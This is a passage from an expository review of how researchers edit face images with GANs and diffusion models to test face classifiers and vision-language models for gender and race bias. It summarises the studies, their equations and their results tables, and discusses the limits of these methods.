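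The gap is fairly harmless for smiles because almost everyone agrees that only the expression should count, so little moral theory is needed. People would find it harder to agree about a system that rated job applicants as "professional", since some employers would insist that grooming is relevant. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend their argument to perceptions of race but say explicitly that empirical tests of discrimination remain possible. Researchers have to state and defend their assumptions about what the category is and what fair treatment requires.

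### The case for testing gender directly

The decision not to edit the "Male" label had a cost. Denton and colleagues did publish the classifier's error rates for that label. It missed 11.2% of smiles on faces labelled "Male" and 5.0% on the rest, while its false positive rates were 11.9% and 16.5%. Makeup and beards might account for these gaps. The paper has no rates for combinations of labels, but one can estimate them from the others by assuming that everyone with a beard and no one with heavy makeup has the "Male" label, which is nearly true in CelebA:

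| Photographs | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Male", beard | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| "Male", no beard | about 13% | about 11% |
| Not "Male", no heavy makeup | about 13% | about 7% |
| Not "Male", heavy makeup | 19.0% | 4.1% |

The two middle rows have almost the same false positive rate, so makeup and beards could account for nearly all of that gap. But the classifier misses noticeably more smiles on beardless faces labelled "Male" than on other faces without heavy makeup. The men in CelebA may smile less broadly, or the classifier may respond to the jaw, the eyebrows, or a combination of features that no single edit captures. Changing all of these features together without changing the smile could help show which explanation is right, but that edit would be much like the one Denton and colleagues refused to make.

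The refusal also probably didn't keep gender out of the experiment. The makeup edit had side effects on beards and hair, which already moved some faces from one gender stereotype towards the other. Avoiding a flawed category can also leave harm to the people in it unmeasured. *Gender Shades* had relied on the categories female and male to expose its error gaps.

Auditors can get much of this information without generating "male" and "female" versions of a face. They can compare error rates on photographs of people who have stated their own gender. They can also edit several named features at once and report the result under those names, for example "longer hair, thinner eyebrows and makeup". This would answer most of the practical questions and take account of the worry about what people might learn from the pictures, although it would still miss any cue that nobody had named.

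### Denton's later work

Denton's doubts about fairness testing went beyond the choice of label. *Saving Face* (2020), which they co-wrote with Gebru, Mitchell and others, is about the ethics of auditing facial recognition and warns that an audit can harm the people it is meant to protect. The same year, Gebru and Denton gave a tutorial for computer vision researchers. According to AIhub's *Tutorial on fairness accountability transparency and ethics in computer vision* (2020), the first part covered who benefits from the technology and whom it harms, and the second covered the ethics of data. In 2021, the biography for Denton's talk on generative AI described their research as a critical study of the "norms, values, and work practices" behind machine learning datasets. For the smile classifier, that would mean asking why CelebA has a "Male" label and who decided which faces to give it.

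*Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision* (Gebru and Denton, 2024), a monograph of about a hundred pages, gives the fullest statement of the later view. Gebru and Denton write that the fairness lens is useful for finding and reducing "a narrow segment of the harms" that computer vision can cause. They sort harms into five types: quality of service, demeaning or stereotyped representation, unequal allocation of opportunities and resources, harm between individuals, and damage to society at large. A smile detector that works less well for some people would mainly belong under quality of service. Making a classifier more accurate may do nothing about the other four types. They are particularly concerned about surveillance, which can become more harmful as it becomes more accurate.

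Gebru and Denton don't reject technical measures, and they cite the smile classifier paper in the monograph. But they also discuss whistleblowing, research funding independent of the military and large companies, and the option of not building a system. This is a change of emphasis more than a reversal, since the 2019 paper had already warned that bias analysis was "not sufficient" and had to be part of a wider examination of facial analysis.

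Denton has since returned to the subject of gender. For *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices* (2025), Eddie Ungless, Denton and colleagues used surveys and focus groups with transgender and nonbinary people to list harmful responses from language models. The people affected helped define what counted as harm, which was not possible with the labels assigned to celebrity photographs in the earlier image analysis.

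## Later ways of editing faces for bias tests, 2020 to 2026

While Denton turned to the social side of fairness testing, other researchers worked on entanglement, the main technical problem the smile experiment left unsolved.

### Giving gender and race their own inputs

Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, blamed the entanglement in the 2019 method on the GAN, which had learned from photographs without any labels. Gender, age, race and everything else about a face end up mixed together in its latent code. They used a different design, called a Fader network. An encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a code $E(x)$, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the photograph from that code and a separate number $a$, which stands for gender or race:

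$$D(E(x), a) \approx x$$

A discriminator is trained to predict $a$ from the code, and the encoder is trained to prevent this. Denton and Birodkar used a similar method in 2017 to keep an object's identity out of its pose code. If the encoder succeeds, the decoder has to get the gender cues from $a$, and a researcher can alter them by changing that one number.

The training photographs still contain correlations, so changing $a$ might also change the smile or the apparent age. Joo and Kärkkäinen therefore made such attributes extra inputs and held them constant. They also kept only the changes to facial skin, leaving the original hair and background.

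They collected 64,500 photographs, mostly by searching for 129 job titles, and made more than 300,000 edited versions. They then tested image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. For each label, they computed how often a service returned it at each value of $a$, divided this by the frequency at the midpoint, and fitted a straight line. If a service returns "nurse" for 4% of gender-neutral faces, and the share rises by 1 percentage point with each unit step towards a more feminine face, the slope is 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25.

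The slopes broadly followed real gender gaps in occupations such as nursing and science. The services were generally less sensitive to race than to gender, but the race edit may just have been weaker. Joo and Kärkkäinen don't report asking people whether one unit of race looked like as big a change as one unit of gender. The edits also left hair unchanged, though it is a strong cue to both race and gender. The gender edit, which Denton and colleagues had declined to make, changes together whatever features distinguish faces labeled "Male" in CelebA, so a slope can't show which feature was responsible.

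### Orthogonal directions and human ratings

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, objected that the 2019 test assumes a generator can change one attribute at a time. That would require training data without correlations, which hardly exists. They tried to reduce the entanglement between attributes and measured what remained. All four authors listed an affiliation with Amazon Web Services, and Amazon sold one of the services that Joo and Kärkkäinen had tested.

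They kept the idea of attribute vectors. They generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2, a newer GAN, paid people to rate the features of each face, and fitted a linear model for each feature. If long hair and a feminine appearance go together in these faces, the hair direction $n_h$ points partly along the gender direction $n_g$. The remedy is to subtract the shared part. For two directions of length 1, the corrected hair direction is:

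$$v_h = n_h - (n_h \cdot n_g)\, n_g$$

This makes $v_h$ orthogonal (perpendicular) to $n_g$, so moving along it doesn't change the output of the linear gender model. For example, if $n_g = (1, 0)$ and $n_h = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $v_h = (0, 0.8)$. In this example, a step along $v_h$ changes the hair model's output by only 80% as much as a step of the same length along $n_h$. The researchers lengthened their steps to compensate for this weaker effect. The correction largely removed a side effect in which shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.

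The correction holds only the output of a linear model constant, so the picture can still change in other ways. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard. Making a dark-skinned man look female tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated.

Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore relied on human ratings for the test itself. They generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each face on each of eight scales, including makeup, smiling and how fake it looked. With the first 5,000 faces included, this made 13,000 faces and 520,000 ratings, which cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each. If the generator was meant to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, the face counted as a man. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each rated feature affected a classifier's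 errors with the other rated features held constant. This let them adjust for the unwanted beards but not for the earrings, which had not been rated.

The team tested two gender classifiers that it had trained itself. On a copy of the parliament portraits from *Gender Shades*, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial services had. On the generated faces, gender, hair length, age and facial hair affected the errors, but skin tone had no consistent effect. The classifiers made more mistakes on women with short hair. Very few light-skinned women in the portraits have short hair, so errors caused by short hair could appear to be caused by dark skin.

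This doesn't refute the gaps reported in *Gender Shades*. Balakrishnan and colleagues didn't test the commercial services, and a generator that skews towards Caucasian-looking faces may not reproduce whatever makes real photographs of darker-skinned people harder to classify. More importantly, a gap in a real population matters whatever its cause, even if a service misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women because of their hair. The cause mainly affects how to fix the gap. The experiment suggests adding training photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, whereas the portraits alone would suggest adding photographs of darker-skinned women.

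Two of the authors later found racial differences in another task. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, tested whether three research models could tell if two pictures showed the same person. The faces were generated, so there was no true answer to compare against. Instead, nine people rated each of 48,000 pairs, and the researchers averaged the middle five ratings. The models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones.

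The two findings are compatible, because recognizing a person is a different task from classifying gender, and the 2023 edits changed facial features as well as skin tone. But Liang and colleagues used race and gender labels from an existing classifier to find their directions. The 2020 team had generally avoided this because a classifier's biases can affect the directions.

### Deciding what should change together

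Denton and colleagues acknowledged that their latent space didn't model how attributes cause one another. Saloni Dash, Vineeth Balasubramanian and Amit Sharma dealt with this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* by adding a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which attributes influence others. Their method encodes a photograph, changes the chosen attribute, and updates any attributes that depend on it. The generator then makes a new image from the updated attributes and the original latent code.

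They tested a classifier trained on CelebA's "attractive" label and defined its bias towards an edit as:

$$\text{bias} = p(0 \to 1) - p(1 \to 0)$$

Here $p(0 \to 1)$ is the share of all images whose classification changes from "not attractive" to "attractive", and $p(1 \to 0)$ is the share that changes the other way. This is the same quantity as the net change in Denton's 2020 revision. But Dash and colleagues also published the total number of flips, so a reader can see when opposite flips cancel:

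| Edit | Classifications flipped | Flips that were towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

In the second row, 0.180 × 0.937 = 0.169 of all images flipped upwards and 0.180 × 0.063 = 0.011 flipped downwards. The difference is 0.157, which matches the published 0.158 apart from rounding. In the last row, which serves as a control, brightening the whole picture flipped even more classifications, but about equally in both directions, so the classifier wasn't simply favouring lighter images.

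Dash and colleagues then retrained the classifier with a penalty for giving different outputs to an image and its edited version. In this comparison, the bias for black hair and pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. But the same generator made the edited images for both retraining and testing, so retraining may have reduced the effect of pale skin less in real photographs than in the generator's images.

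They followed Denton in not editing the "Male" label, because they thought social perceptions of gender were too inconsistent for a reliable causal graph. The approach's main weakness is this need for someone to get the graph right. The hair and skin edits are also a weak test of the approach, since those attributes apparently affect only the image and not one another. A separate experiment, in which youth influenced grey hair, made more use of the graph.

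In *CAD-VAE*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid using a graph because drawing one takes expert knowledge that is often unavailable. Their model reserves part of the latent code for features related to both the label it predicts and the sensitive attribute. In CelebA, for example, a moustache is related to both attractiveness and gender. The model can learn these correlations, but a person still has to decide whether a test for gender bias should change the moustache.

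### Editing by written instruction

Newer studies often use diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise and can follow written instructions. Ramesh, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Counterfactual Faces*, generated 4,800 faces of men and women from four ethnic groups and made 19 edits to each, such as adding glasses or a beard. After filtering out bad edits, they tested the image-understanding model in Instagram's Android app. Adding sunglasses raised the model's "sunglass" score by 0.68 for East Asian men but only 0.39 for Black women.

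The editor may have caused this, rather than a bias in Instagram's model, by drawing larger or darker sunglasses on some faces than on others. The editor did work better on some groups than on others. When people checked five examples of each edit per group, none of the "young" edits of Black men, Black women or Indian men passed, so an auditor could not have used them to test for age bias in those groups.

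In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations and instructed a Gemini image editor to change only the apparent race and gender of the face, producing ten versions of each photograph. Then they showed pairs of versions to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked which person appeared to earn more.

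The models tended to choose male versions when asked about income, and female versions when asked whom a user would feel more comfortable approaching. Chen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the order of the pictures reversed, and discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model declined to answer. A forced choice shows the direction of a preference better than its size, since a model with a slight preference could choose the same face every time. The disparities also varied substantially when the researchers asked for a salary band or a specific salary.

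To test an image generator, researchers can vary the prompt and examine the resulting pictures. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, describes one such framework, TIBET. Other audits count who appears in the generated pictures. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used a classifier to sort generated faces by apparent race and compared the result with a global reference population. For the model Proteus, the distance between the two distributions was 0.81, meaning that 81% of its faces would have to change racial category to match the reference population. The classifier may have misjudged some faces, but it almost never confused Asian and white faces in a validation test, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

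### Passing the edit test while failing a group

A classifier whose predictions stay the same after every edit may still have very different error rates for different groups. Suppose it labels everyone with long hair as blond. If an edit makes a woman's face look male but leaves her hair long, the prediction stays the same and the classifier passes the test. But women have long hair more often than men, so the classifier will wrongly label more women than men as blond.

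Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, identified conditions under which a classifier that passes the individual test also treats groups equally. Jung, Yu and colleagues (presented at a conference in 2024, posted online in 2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, found that this does not hold for face images. In a table of personal records, sex is usually a fixed fact that no other entry causes, but in a photograph it is a set of visible cues, such as a beard or a jawline, that go together with hair length without causing it.

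They proved a limit on how large the group gap can be for a classifier that passes the individual test perfectly:

$$\big|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=0, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=1, Y=y)\big| \le \sum_{X_Y} P(X_Y \mid Y=y) \max_{X_G, X_G'} \big|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid X_Y, X_G) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid X_Y, X_G')\big|$$

The left side is the difference in predictions $\hat{Y}$ between the two sexes, $A=0$ and $A=1$, among people with the same true label $Y$. On the right, $X_Y$ is the part of the image that shows the label and $X_G$ is the part that shows a correlated feature such as hair length. The right side is the most that predictions can change, on average, when only hair length changes. If hair length has no effect on the classifier, the difference between the sexes has to be zero.

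Jung and colleagues tested this on classifiers that detect blond hair in CelebA. They compared ordinary training with a method that penalizes different outputs for a face and its sex-edited version, and with their own remedy, called counterfactual knowledge distillation:

| Training method | Predictions changed by the sex edit | Largest gap between the sexes | Predictions changed by a hair-length edit | Accuracy |
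|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% | 95.5% |
| Penalty for different outputs | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% | 94.1% |
| Knowledge distillation | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% | 93.1% |

The penalty made the classifier less sensitive to facial cues of sex but more sensitive to hair length, and the gap between the sexes grew. Jung and colleagues suggest that when training blocks one shortcut, the classifier relies more on another. To fix this, they average the internal responses of the ordinary classifier, the "teacher", to the original and edited faces, and train a new classifier to match that average for both. This gave by far the smallest gap but lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

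Training a smile classifier to ignore makeup could likewise make it rely more on hair length, and a second makeup test would show only the improvement. An auditor would also have to compare the classifier's error rates on real photographs.

### How researchers check their edits now

Researchers still edit faces with latent directions. To produce training data for expression detectors, Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues found linear directions in the latent code of a diffusion model and made them orthogonal to directions for features such as glasses (*Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, 2026). They warn that this correction can weaken an edit when the edited feature really does overlap with the other one, so they chose by trial which directions to remove.

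Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, also work in a latent space, but they don't choose a feature to change in advance. They change the latent code in small steps, each in the direction that most raises or lowers the classifier's score, until the score reaches a target. Then they measure which labelled features have changed. This method could find a bias nobody had thought to test for. With a smile classifier, though, the search may just change the smile, which is what the classifier is supposed to detect.

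Whatever the editing method, nobody can photograph the same person with only one feature changed and compare the result with the edit. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, name this lack of an observable right answer as a difficulty in evaluating such images. Researchers therefore produce more images than they need and discard the bad ones:

| Study | Images produced | Images kept | Main check |
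|---|---|---|---|
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | 8,000 | 5,713 (71%) | Human ratings |
| Ramesh and colleagues | 91,200 | 15,542 (17%) | Automatic detectors, including GPT-4o |
| Jung and colleagues, CelebA | 720 | 230 (32%) | Votes by five people |
| Jung and colleagues, second photo set | 632 | 144 (23%) | Votes by five people |

The percentages can't be used to rank the editors, because the standards for accepting pairs differed. Jung and colleagues accepted some pairs in which makeup had changed along with the apparent sex, because their editor tended to remove it. That does little harm in a test of a blond-hair classifier, but it would spoil a test of whether makeup affects a smile score. But strict filtering leaves the faces that the editor handles well, which may not be typical.

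Automatic filters also let mistakes through. When Ramesh and colleagues asked people to check 751 of the edited faces that had passed the filters, they approved only 564 (75%), even though each face needed just one person's approval. Chen and colleagues report that 97.9% of their images showed the intended race and gender, but that figure doesn't measure whether the expression stayed the same, so they had to check that separately.

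Kirchner and colleagues measured facial movements with commercial software and found that the average correlation between movements fell from 0.16 in real images to 0.09 in generated ones. Software is much cheaper than half a million human ratings, but using it as the only check in a bias test is risky because, like human raters, it may have the same bias as the classifier.
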